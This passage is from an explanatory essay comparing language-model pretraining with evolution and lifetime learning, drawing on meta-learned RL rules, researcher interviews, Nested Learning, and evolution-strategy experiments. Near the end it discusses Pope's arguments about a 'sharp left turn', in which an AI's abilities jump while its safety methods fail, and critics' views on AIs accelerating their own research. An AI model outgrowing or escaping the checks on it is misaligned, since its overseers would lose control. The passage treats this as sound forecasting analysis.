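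The Disco103 rule carries a memory from one update to the next, and Luo had to find out by experiment what this memory does. Luo compared normal runs with runs that reset the memory to zero at each update. In a simple game of catching a falling object, agents in the normal runs learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. With the memory reset, they learned well only for multipliers from one to a thousand. No programmer had designed this tolerance for small rewards. This is close to the situation Byrnes thought unlikely, in which people have a working learning algorithm but don't know how it works.

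People still designed much of the system around the rule. They decided what kinds of information the rule would receive and what it would produce, and the agents change their weights by gradient descent. The search replaced a large part of the design work that Byrnes assigns to engineers, but not all of it.

The discovered rule isn't better everywhere, either. Gaspard used it to train small agents for 4 million steps on six human-designed tasks, along with DQN, a human-designed algorithm from 2015. He also tested GREMLIN, a rule he had discovered himself with the DiscoRL method. His training games were sixteen artificial ones in which random neural networks determined both the effects of actions and the rewards. The average scores over five agents were:

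| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two tasks and lost on four. These agents were much smaller than the ones in the original search and received the game state as a list of numbers instead of images, so the results are more evidence of limits on how far the rule transfers than evidence against the original findings. In Luo's comparisons, Disco103 scored 0.94 to DQN's 0.77 on one task without breaks between rounds, but 0.73 to DQN's 0.96 on another.

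GREMLIN used a much smaller search, which took about 616 GPU-hours and 225 million steps. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better than agents trained with the untrained version on all 26 games that Gaspard tried, but DQN still did better on most of them.

Search can find improvements here, perhaps partly because human design has been less thorough than Byrnes's argument suggests. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often adapt algorithms from other kinds of machine learning for reinforcement learning, although these algorithms are not the best fit.

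Researchers have since used language models in the search. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model altered and recombined complete update rules under instructions to avoid the standard mechanisms. The resulting algorithms were competitive on several benchmarks after the researchers tuned their settings. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median improvement of 39.8% across 17 tasks over its own version of SAC, another human-designed algorithm. The gain was 114% on one running task and 0.9% on one walking task.

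These searches use the vocabulary of evolution, but their changes to code come from a language model rather than random mutation. The model was trained on text that includes human research on the subject. It fills the engineers' role in Byrnes's table, so these searches are weaker evidence for the evolution analogy than DiscoRL, where the rule began as random numbers.

DiscoRL also shows that the biological counterpart of gradient descent depends on what the gradient adjusts. One gradient process changes the learning rule over many agents' lifetimes, as selection changes the genes that shape learning. Another changes each agent's weights during its own lifetime, as experience changes a brain. Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights under a rule that people wrote, so discovering new learning rules for game-playing agents does not by itself move pretraining to a different row of Byrnes's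 table.

### Where language models depart from lifetime learning

In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes himself argues that imitation learning is very important in language models and absent from human brains. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next word. A child copying a tennis serve can see the serve but not the commands that the player's brain sent to the muscles, so she has to try movements and notice what happens.

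In 2026 Byrnes added that a model cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning indefinitely. He thinks a model reading a text can choose only among hypotheses that its training has made available, and that the right one will often be far outside that range, however long the text is. If developers repeatedly collected new data and ran gradient descent on it, Byrnes would attribute the continued learning to the code that runs this loop, not to anything the model had learned by imitation. He treats how much today's models owe to the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining as a separate question.

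His later view makes pretraining a weaker match for lifetime learning, but it does not restore the match with evolution. Pretraining and lifetime learning both make lasting changes to the network that does the thinking. However, much of an animal's learning requires failed actions, while a model takes no actions during pretraining. Reinforcement learning is closer to the animal's case because the model learns from its own attempts.

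## The view that pretraining lies between the two or matches neither

Pretraining resembles an animal's learning in some ways and natural selection in others, so it may have no single counterpart. Between September 2025 and February 2026, four AI researchers discussed the question with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. None of them accepted a simple match with either process, but they disagreed about why.

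### Amodei's spectrum

In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a hierarchy in people that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reaction. He suggested that the phases of a language model fall on the same spectrum, but between those points. Pretraining and the reinforcement learning after it would lie between evolution and the learning a person does on the spot. In-context learning would lie between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

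Amodei was trying to explain why models need trillions of tokens when no person sees trillions of words. He said a model starts from random weights, whereas a human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. But once trained, a model adapts very well to new material within a context of up to a million tokens. He offered the spectrum tentatively and said he didn't know the full answer.

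His reasons support a slightly different claim, that training does the jobs of both evolution and lifetime learning, as one person might both design and build a house. That is different from doing something halfway between the two. If training does both jobs, some of its compute replaces selection and some replaces learning. The comparison with biological costs depends on how much goes to each, which can't be determined from describing training as "in between".

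Patel objected that the account made it hard to explain why whole companies build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, to teach models to use a particular programming interface or the messaging program Slack. If pretraining is inefficient because it does evolution's work, and produces a model that learns quickly from its context, developers should not need to build so many environments.

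Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't aim to cover every skill. He compared the environments to the text used to train early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalize well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could, for example, continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out how they were related. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize similarly as training expands from math competitions to code and many other tasks.

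This answers the objection if training on some programs makes a model better at learning others. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a less flattering explanation in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He had heard that AI companies have teams producing new environments, and he suspected they take inspiration from the tests used to compare models. He likened the resulting models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. Neither Amodei nor Sutskever gave measurements that would settle how far the training carries over.

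### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025). He sees it as a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. Evolution gives a newborn zebra the abilities it needs to run after its mother within minutes. Karpathy doesn't know how to run evolution on a computer, but developers can train a network to imitate internet documents, which also builds in a lot of knowledge and ability.

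Evolution and pretraining match in function, since both come before learning from experience and give the learner something to start with. Their mechanisms are very different, because selection works through genomes that have to grow a brain, while pretraining adjusts the weights directly to match text that people wrote. Karpathy stresses this difference himself, saying that developers are building "ghosts" and not animals because models come from imitating people.

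One of his own failures supports the claim about function. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It had no pretrained language model, so it pressed keys and clicked without much direction and earned rewards too rarely to learn from them. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, with much better results. This is not a controlled comparison, because other methods and hardware also improved. But the lack of a language model is a plausible explanation for the failure, since reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until the agent sometimes succeeds.

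Patel questioned whether evolution and pretraining provide similar starting points. He argued that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. The contrast is too sharp for the zebra, which inherits a nearly finished skill, but it fits much of what people know.

Karpathy agreed that the point was fair and said that pretraining stores knowledge and, separately, builds circuits for tasks such as in-context learning. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to remove some of it and keep a "cognitive core" that can still reason and learn. If he is right, only part of what pretraining produces corresponds to what Patel thinks evolution provides.

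Karpathy also disagrees with Amodei about in-context learning. He compares text in a model's context to working memory, and knowledge in its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Amodei places in-context learning closer to long-term learning. They may be describing different features, since Karpathy focuses on how directly the model can use the text and Amodei on how much the model can learn from it.

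Karpathy also does not think reinforcement learning matches how people learn to solve problems well. He believes people use it mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. On this view, adding reinforcement learning after pretraining does not make a model's training as similar to a human lifetime as it might seem.

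Even if pretraining serves the same function as evolution, that is weak evidence that their costs correspond. Selection penalized brains that were slow or needed a lot of food, but pretraining could provide an equally useful starting point without penalizing a network for needing a lot of compute to run.

### Sutskever's and Sutton's doubts

Sutskever told Patel that he didn't think pretraining had a human analog. Patel suggested two candidates, the first fifteen or so years of life and the three billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw similarities with both, and said pretraining is an attempt to fill both roles, but he thought the differences were large.

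Pretraining differs from childhood in the amount of data and in what the learner gets from it. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make some of the mistakes that models made in 2025.

Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspected that emotions shape what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final outcome is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for instance, can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game. Evolution may have built part of this function into people, and Sutskever was unsure whether pretraining could supply it.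 One remembered case is weak evidence, because the injury may have damaged more than the man's emotions.

His other argument is about skills too new for evolution to have prepared people for them, such as math and programming. Driving is different, because teenagers can learn it in about ten hours but start with eyesight that evolved over many millions of years. Patel remarked that models were already better than the average person at math and programming, but Sutskever was talking about how well people learn them. He took this as a sign that people may have a better way of learning, in addition to any useful knowledge they are born with.

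This counts against the idea that more built-in knowledge would make up for the absence of evolution. Evolution could still be relevant, since selection presumably also produced the better way of learning. Patel's description of evolution as a search for a learning algorithm fits Sutskever's argument well.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, objects to the kind of information that pretraining uses. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things and seeing the consequences, and that they are never shown the correct action. A language model learns from examples of what to say next, which it doesn't get in what Sutton calls its normal life. When Patel brought up school, Sutton withdrew the word "never" but called formal schooling an exception and said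 that squirrels learn about the world without it.

Patel answered that a model in pretraining also makes predictions and is corrected when they are wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not a prediction of what the world will do in response. Patel's description is accurate for pretraining, when the output is a prediction about someone else's text, and Sutton's is accurate for when the model is in use and the same output becomes its own action. An animal's predictions and actions are separate in a way that a language model's are not, since an animal can expect a branch to break without deciding to break it.

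Sutton also denies that pretraining can provide a prior, meaning initial knowledge that later experience can refine. He argues that a prior is a first guess at the truth, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say and so no truth to guess at. This seems too strong. Text contains many records of what happened after people acted. Developers can also add a goal later and test whether a pretrained network reaches it sooner than an untrained one, and Karpathy's experience with web agents suggests that it does. When Patel mentioned the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that math is a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves.

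Sutton also wants models to keep learning because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for anyone to teach a model in advance about every client and workplace it will encounter. He has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The company aims to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Such a system would have to draw the energy for learning and thinking from the same supply, as a brain does.

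### Levels ordered by how often they change

If a model keeps learning while people use it, the boundary between training and inference becomes less useful. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing it with a series of levels. The paper describes a model as a set of learning processes, each with its own data, and sorts them into levels by how many times they update per data point.

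Most language models use a design called the transformer. Its attention mechanism takes account of every new token, while its feedforward blocks, which store much of the knowledge from pretraining, never change while the model is in use. Behrouz and colleagues assign these parts update frequencies of infinity and zero, respectively, and the transformer has no parts that update at rates in between.

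They treat both parts as learners because some kinds of attention perform a step of gradient descent. In linear attention, the network keeps a grid of numbers M as its memory. It turns each token into a key k and a value v, and updates the memory by

M_new = M_old + vkᵀ.

Now suppose the error is −⟨Mk, v⟩, which is low when looking up the key returns something that points strongly in the direction of the value. The gradient of this error with respect to M is −vkᵀ, so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds vkᵀ to the memory M, exactly as linear attention does. For example, if M starts at zero, the key is (1, 0) and the value is 3, then M becomes (3, 0), and looking up the same key returns 3. Ordinary attention fits the description less directly, because it keeps all the keys and values and takes a weighted average of the values.

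Behrouz and colleagues also describe pretraining as in-context learning in which the context is the whole training set. This description fits only under their very broad definition of in-context learning, which includes any adaptation to a context, whether or not the weights change.

Their practical proposal is to add levels between the extremes. A "continuum memory system" replaces the single feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Each block collects gradients over its own number of tokens, C, and then changes its weights:

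θ_new = θ_old − (sum over the last C tokens of step size × gradient).

Three blocks with C set to 512, 2,048 and 8,192 would update 32, 8 and 2 times while the model processes 16,384 tokens. The fastest block adapts to the current passage, while the slowest preserves more of what came earlier. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it and can help restore it.

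The test model, Hope, combines this chain with a memory module that changes how it produces keys and values as it reads. Behrouz and colleagues trained versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. At that size, after 100 billion training tokens, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
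| Transformer | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| Titans, an earlier model with a similar memory | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope | 14.39 | 58.0% |

The chain of blocks accounts for only a modest part of Hope's lead. In a separate comparison, removing the chain lowered average accuracy from 58.1% to 57.3%. Preventing the model from adapting how it produces values lowered accuracy to 55.1%.

In a more direct test of the extra levels, models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English from material in their context. When a model without the extra levels learned one language after the other, its performance dropped so far that it was relying almost entirely on its pretraining. Hope with three extra levels nearly matched the simpler model's performance from learning each language separately. In another experiment, Behrouz and colleagues added levels to existing Llama 3 models and trained them on a further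 15 billion tokens. These models were better at sorting text into categories that the researchers introduced in stages.

Intermediate levels did not substitute well for attention when a task depended on exact recall. On a test of finding the right item among several in a text of about 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61.4, Hope scored 14.8, and a version of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8. Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to store more.

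The design's biological motivation is weaker than its experimental support. Behrouz and colleagues point to brain waves, which range from slow rhythms below 8 cycles per second to fast ones above 30. But these are rhythms in neurons' activity, and their frequencies don't measure how often synapses undergo lasting change. The scheme also has no level for evolution. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) argue that a network's architecture and its training rule are the same kind of thing at different levels, but people chose Hope's levels and how often each one updates.

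### What "in between" predicts

Update frequency can give "in between" a definite meaning. Suppose that people encounter 10,000 words a day and have children at 25. A lineage then encounters about 91 million words per generation, while a single remark can change someone's synapses. A training run that updates the weights after every 4 million tokens, or roughly 3 million words, falls between the two. In clock time, though, the same run may update every few seconds, which is much closer to the pace of synapses than to that of generations. Neither measure shows how well the process generalizes or how many resources it uses.

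Amodei's view yields predictions only if we also assume that training first does what evolution did and so produces a fast learner. Broader training should then reduce the practice a model needs on each new program. If models still needed a purpose-built environment for every unfamiliar program, however many others they had trained on, that would be evidence against his view. A second test would be to start a network with more brainlike wiring. It should need far less text if random initial weights are a major reason why models need so much. If it didn't need far less, Sutskever's explanation, that people have a better way of learning, would look stronger.

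Pretraining might also not belong between evolution and lifetime learning if it has an important feature that neither shares. Its use of text written by millions of people may be one. The closest human counterpart is culture, which Patel raised with Sutton, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find, kill and safely eat a seal, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. Learning from what other people have worked out is a much larger part of how language models are trained. The people who wrote the text, and those they learned from, had already gone through many failed attempts, and a model's training compute includes none of that effort.

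## Whether selection and gradient descent follow the same mathematics

Another way to compare selection with training is to write each as a rule for updating a list of numbers and check whether the rules agree. For simple versions of selection they do, at least on average. This is only limited help in comparing how much work each requires, because two procedures can follow the same path while one does far more work per step.

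### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, train a network without calculating any slopes. The network has weights x and a loss U(x), which is the error that training should reduce. Their procedure is:

1. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ².
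2. Measure the change in the loss, ΔU.
3. Keep the mutated network if the loss did not rise. If it rose, keep the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Repeat.

The number β sets how strict the procedure is. At β = 0 every mutation survives, and at infinite β no harmful mutation does.

For a tiny mutation ε, the change in loss is close to ε·∇U, where ∇U is the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights. The procedure then accepts every downhill mutation, and accepts an uphill one with a probability of about 1 − β(ε·∇U). If it accepted everything, the average step would be zero, since each mutation is as likely as its opposite. The slight shortage of uphill steps is what moves the network, and it works out to

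average change in x per step = −(βσ²/2) ∇U.

This is gradient descent with a learning rate, or step size, of βσ²/2. Each weight also jitters randomly around the average path, with a variance of σ² per step.

Suppose that σ is 0.01, β is 10 and one weight has a constant slope of 1. The learning rate is then 0.0005, so the weight drifts downhill by about 0.0005 per step, while the jitter moves it by about 0.01 in either direction. But the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the jitter only in proportion to the square root of that number, so both reach 0.2 after 400 steps. After 40,000 steps the weight has drifted by 20, with a jitter of about 2.

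With infinite β, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π) whether the slope is steep or gentle. Whitelam and colleagues tested this strict version on a network with 90 weights trained to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to the path of gradient descent with the same fixed step length, apart from some differences in the largest weights. Larger mutations made the match worse.

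The average here is over separate runs that never compete, and no network leaves offspring. The acceptance rule comes from physics, where it describes particles at a given temperature. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) accepts the mathematics but calls the result "scientifically inert" for evolutionary biologists.

### A simplified model of natural selection

A similar argument, slightly closer to biology, starts with a parent that produces two offspring differing by a mutation, one of which becomes the next parent. The fitter offspring is more likely to become that parent, and a larger fitness advantage never lowers its chance. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, their components perpendicular to the fitness gradient cancel on average, so the expected step points directly up the gradient.

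The argument holds only if the fitness function never changes and the genome consists of a fixed number of continuous values. It extends to larger populations if each mutation either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next one appears, and to several mutations at once if the exchange of genes eventually mixes them through the population.

Critics of the argument have granted that such a model climbs the gradient with some noise, but denied that this makes it equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, because the noise has a different source. In training, the noise comes from using a random sample of the data. If two weights have true slopes of zero, but their slopes on any single example always have the same sign, training will push them up or down together, whereas the selection model will move them independently. A defender can reply that environments vary too.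 A run of dry years could favor two traits together, so a model that included the weather would have correlated noise.

Selection and gradient descent also differ in what determines the step size. In the selection model, it depends on how the chance of winning responds to an advantage, so the effective learning rate can change with the gradient. In plain gradient descent, the programmer sets that rate. Defenders answer that popular variants of gradient descent, such as Adam, also rescale their steps, and that nobody's conclusions about evolution and AI depend on which variant a developer uses. Critics reply that the variants differ in speed and in the solutions they find, which is why people keep developing new ones.

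As this dispute shows, the fact that selection follows the gradient on average is weak evidence that it resembles training in other ways. Almost any method that tests only tiny changes and treats all directions alike will do the same, because only the gradient can give it a direction. With larger steps, selection and gradient descent differ, because the effect of a real mutation also depends on the curvature of the fitness function, which a gradient step ignores.

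The model also leaves out the splitting of populations into species and the effect of other animals' behavior on an animal's fitness. Its defenders concede this, but they don't expect species to matter for predicting what training produces, since a training run has one set of weights that cannot split. They take the effect of other animals more seriously and compare it to self-play, in which an AI trains against copies of itself. They also accept that a genome may correspond better to training settings than to a finished model, so the proof is compatible with Byrnes's table.

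### The replicator and Price equations

Biologists have their own equations for selection, and these resemble gradient descent without any special acceptance rule. The replicator equation, in its form for separate generations, is

Δq = q(w − 1),

where q is a type's share of the population and w is its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average. In the earlier example, where 10% of animals had a 5% advantage in offspring, the carriers' relative fitness is 1.05/1.005, or about 1.045, and their share rises by about 0.0045.

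The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into two terms. The first is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, and the second covers changes between parent and offspring. The covariance equals the slope of relative fitness with respect to the trait times the trait's variance. If carriers have a trait value of 1 and other animals 0, the slope is about 0.050 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Their product is again 0.0045.

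The variance scales the effect of selection, as a learning rate scales a gradient step. When half of the animals are carriers, the variance is 0.25, and the same 5% advantage raises their share by 1.2 percentage points in a generation. When all or none are carriers, the variance is zero and selection has no effect.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to a formula that covers natural selection, stochastic gradient descent, Adam and many other methods:

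Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here f is a force, usually the slope of performance, and M rescales it. The term b includes effects such as momentum, which carries earlier steps forward, and ξ is noise. M contains the variances and covariances of the population's traits for selection, and is a constant for plain gradient descent. Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis". It gives a common notation for how methods differ, so two methods fitting it is not evidence that they will produce similar minds or need similar resources.

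Grimmer makes a stronger connection by deriving stochastic gradient descent and several related methods from population genetics, for an asexual population with continuous genomes. These methods faithfully simulate evolution once a programmer adds noise whose form depends on the mutation rate and on how the population's variance is changing. Adam also needs a change to its momentum term. The derivation answers the complaint about borrowing from physics, but it leaves out the biological costs. In an animal population, the variance consists of differences among living animals, some of them worse off than others, and the population has to keep producing these animals.

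### What it costs to find the gradient

In a network with n = 1,000,000 weights, a mutation that moves each weight about one unit up or down at random has a total length of √n = 1,000 units, by Pythagoras's theorem. Its component along the gradient is about one unit, the same as along any other direction. Only 1/√n of its length, or a thousandth, therefore helps or hurts to first order. Testing the mutation gives a single number about the gradient's million slopes, one for each weight.

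Averaging over many mutations reduces the sideways part slowly. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a program that tests K mutations and averages them, giving more weight to those that scored well. The part along the gradient keeps its expected size, while the sideways part shrinks by a factor of √K. To bring the sideways part down from 1,000 units to one, K has to be about a million. The share of a single mutation that lies along the gradient falls with √n, but the number of mutations needed to cancel the noise rises with n.

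In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove a matching formula for a loss that is nearly linear over the length of a mutation. With n parameters and K mutations, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is (n + 1)/K times the gradient's squared length. The method they analyze tests each mutation in both directions, which takes two runs of the network. For a network with a million parameters, a million mutations therefore take two million runs, and the error is about as large as the gradient. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient's length takes about 200 million runs.

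Backpropagation, the backward pass described earlier, finds all million slopes exactly for the sampled data. It takes about three times as much computation as one run, including the run itself. Random mutation therefore needs roughly 700,000 times as much computation as backpropagation on the same data, and its estimate is much worse.

This calculation exaggerates the practical difference because training doesn't need an accurate gradient at every step. Noise also averages out over many steps, as it did for the single weight. The sideways movement does little harm if the loss is nearly flat in most directions.

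### Language models tuned by random mutation

An evolution strategy makes randomly altered copies of a model, scores them, and moves the original by the average of the alterations, weighted by score. Earlier work on networks with at most a few million weights often used 10,000 copies or more. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 copies to tune all the weights of large language models with up to 8 billion weights.

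The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Tuning with the evolution strategy raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55.1%. In most cases the evolution strategy matched reinforcement learning with less than 20% as many puzzle attempts.

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways part of each update should be about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Dailey and colleagues found that after the early stages of such runs, all 30 copies usually did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Their explanation is that the copies all lose about the same amount of performance because they lie at nearly the same distance from the original. The remaining differences between their scores still indicate which directions are better. Moving a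 short way toward the best copy alone also worked, but not as well as using the weighted average.

Evolution strategies differ from biological evolution in how they use failed variants. The original model stays intact even when its altered copies fail, and it then takes a small step based on all their scores. Animals could not evolve this way, because each generation has to descend from animals that survived and bred. Recombination can bring together mutations from different animals, but it cannot average in the results of those that left no offspring.

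The comparison with reinforcement learning also favors evolution strategies, because these tasks supply no correct next word to copy and reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradient from sampled answers too. The 700,000-fold gap assumes that backpropagation can differentiate the error directly, as it can in pretraining. The models had also already learned most of what they needed in pretraining, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to change a model in relatively few directions.

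Some of the cost shows up as unnecessary movement. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The two reached similar accuracy when trained on single tasks, but the evolution strategy changed the weights 87 to 107 times as much. According to their theory, most of this is a random walk whose length after T steps is

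α√(nT/K),

where α is the step size. With their settings of α = 0.00075 and K = 30, the formula gives about 87 after the 100 steps of the first task and 173 after all 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, so almost all the movement was random.

The movement did some harm. Over the four tasks, the model trained with the evolution strategy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the one trained with GRPO ended at 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

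Pretraining from scratch is a harder test. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, developed EGGROLL, which builds each alteration from thin matrices so that a GPU can run a huge number of copies efficiently. With 1,048,576 copies, a small language model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. The mutation run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two did far worse. The models had different designs, and the transformer used plain gradient descent without the usual refinements, so the lower loss is weak evidence that mutation found better weights. The experiment does show that mutation can pretrain a language model with enough copies.

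Better methods can reduce the number of runs needed. Kaya and Hashemi compared each copy with the average of the others instead of testing every alteration in both directions. This halved the squared error for the same number of runs. On a 14-billion-weight model, it raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 71.2% to 79.1% in the same training time. But the error still depends on the number of weights, so backpropagation keeps its advantage where exact slopes are available.

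### Who pays for a step

The equations that connect selection with gradient descent leave out the time and resources needed to test a mutation. In the formula of Whitelam and colleagues, the learning rate is βσ²/2 whether a test takes a millisecond on a chip or the lifetime of a mouse. When their program rejects a mutation, it restores the old weights and loses only the computation for the test, whereas selection rejects a mutation when an animal dies early or fails to breed. Backpropagation has no rejected candidates. The formula also leaves out how many bits of information a population can gain per generation.

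Selection and gradient descent may also optimize different functions. If a mutation makes a mouse's brain use 5% more energy without improving its behavior, the mouse needs more food, so the fitness gradient points away from the mutation. If a network uses 5% more computation without predicting any better, a loss that measures only prediction error stays the same, so gradient descent doesn't push the network toward using less computation.

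If using more computation lowers the score, and small changes to the weights can reduce that use, the equivalence supports the claim that gradient descent will tend to reduce it for the same reason that selection would. Whether AI training meets those conditions depends on the score and the design that developers choose, which the equations do not determine.

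## How much compute and information goes into each level

The shared equations also don't specify how much computation goes into each level or how much information comes out. Some figures for animals and models are reliable, but others are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and several well-known conclusions depend on these guesses.

### A billion updates per generation

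Pope compares selection with lifetime learning by counting updates. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. At that rate, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to update the gene pool once.

Pope uses this count to argue against the forecast of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much stronger and more general while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to human history, where abilities grew rapidly after a long period of slow biological change. Pope argues that this happened because almost all the learning in animal evolution took place in individual brains and was lost when they died. Any species that could pass on what its members had learned would therefore gain enormously, and human culture made that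 possible. He calculates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of a generation's learning enters the culture.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. Their best known way to use a given budget is to train one big model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope also cites a nested training method that used 10 to 40 times as much compute in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later work removed almost all of the inner loop's compute and got about the same performance.

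The 100,000-fold figure is uncertain because it treats one brain update as equivalent to one generation of selection. Nobody has measured the assumed rate of two updates per second, and synapses change in many places at once and at different speeds. But even if the count of learning steps is a thousand times too high, learning still takes about 100 times as many steps as selection.

The same count is little help in deciding where training belongs. A run on 16 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million makes 4 million updates, far fewer than 1.2 billion but more than the roughly 240,000 generations since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated (taking 6 million years and 25 years per generation). Each update adjusts every weight using more text than most people read in years, so it is hardly comparable to half a second of experience.

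### The dispute about culture

Critics dispute the biology in Pope's account. Many animals pass on more than their genes. The young copy their parents, mothers send hormonal signals before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the cortex respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. These neurons look useful for imitation, and they take up a lot of tissue. One critic argues that if passing on more learning brought so much benefit for so little effort, it is odd that no species took advantage of it before humans.

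This critic suggests that culture was a new kind of search in which practices spread from brain to brain and compete. Such a search could accelerate abruptly once a typical practice spread to more than one new brain. In the critic's toy example, reciting a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. A species could have the capacity to pass on 128 bits for a million years without finding the right string.

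Pope answered that the older channels are saturated. They give each generation a roughly fixed advantage over what its genes provide, whereas human culture lets the advantage keep growing. He added that wasted learning was necessary for the human jump but not sufficient. The critic was not persuaded, because a monkey's imitation circuits could apparently transmit much more than monkeys pass on, so the limit may have been whether transmitting more was worthwhile. And if the jump also needed other, unspecified conditions, it is unclear what it implies for AI.

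The dates partly support the critic. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If the ability to pass on learning was all that had been missing, the delay needs an explanation. It might be that knowledge accumulated slowly in small, scattered populations.

A second critic accepted more of the story but rejected its lesson for AI. The critic argued that a similar jump could follow if AIs improve AI research or gather their own training data, because this is much like people working out how to teach their children. The critic also saw no reason why the inner process must be billions of times stronger than the outer one before it causes trouble. Finally, the critic argued that people would surely find it reassuring if civilization had taken millions of years of steady gains, so the actual history must be some evidence for concern.

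Pope replied that he had ruled out only a jump with the same cause as the human one. His original post allows for fast progress by both of the routes the critic named, though he expects it to be less abrupt. He also argued that the human jump can't show that optimization processes have a general tendency toward jumps, because the billionfold disparity would have produced it with or without such a tendency. The argument holds if his explanation of the jump is correct, which the first critic doubts.

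This dispute matters less for comparing costs than for forecasting, because no participant denies that brains learn far more than selection can store in genes. They disagree about why some of that learning began to accumulate.

### What developers spend on runs they discard

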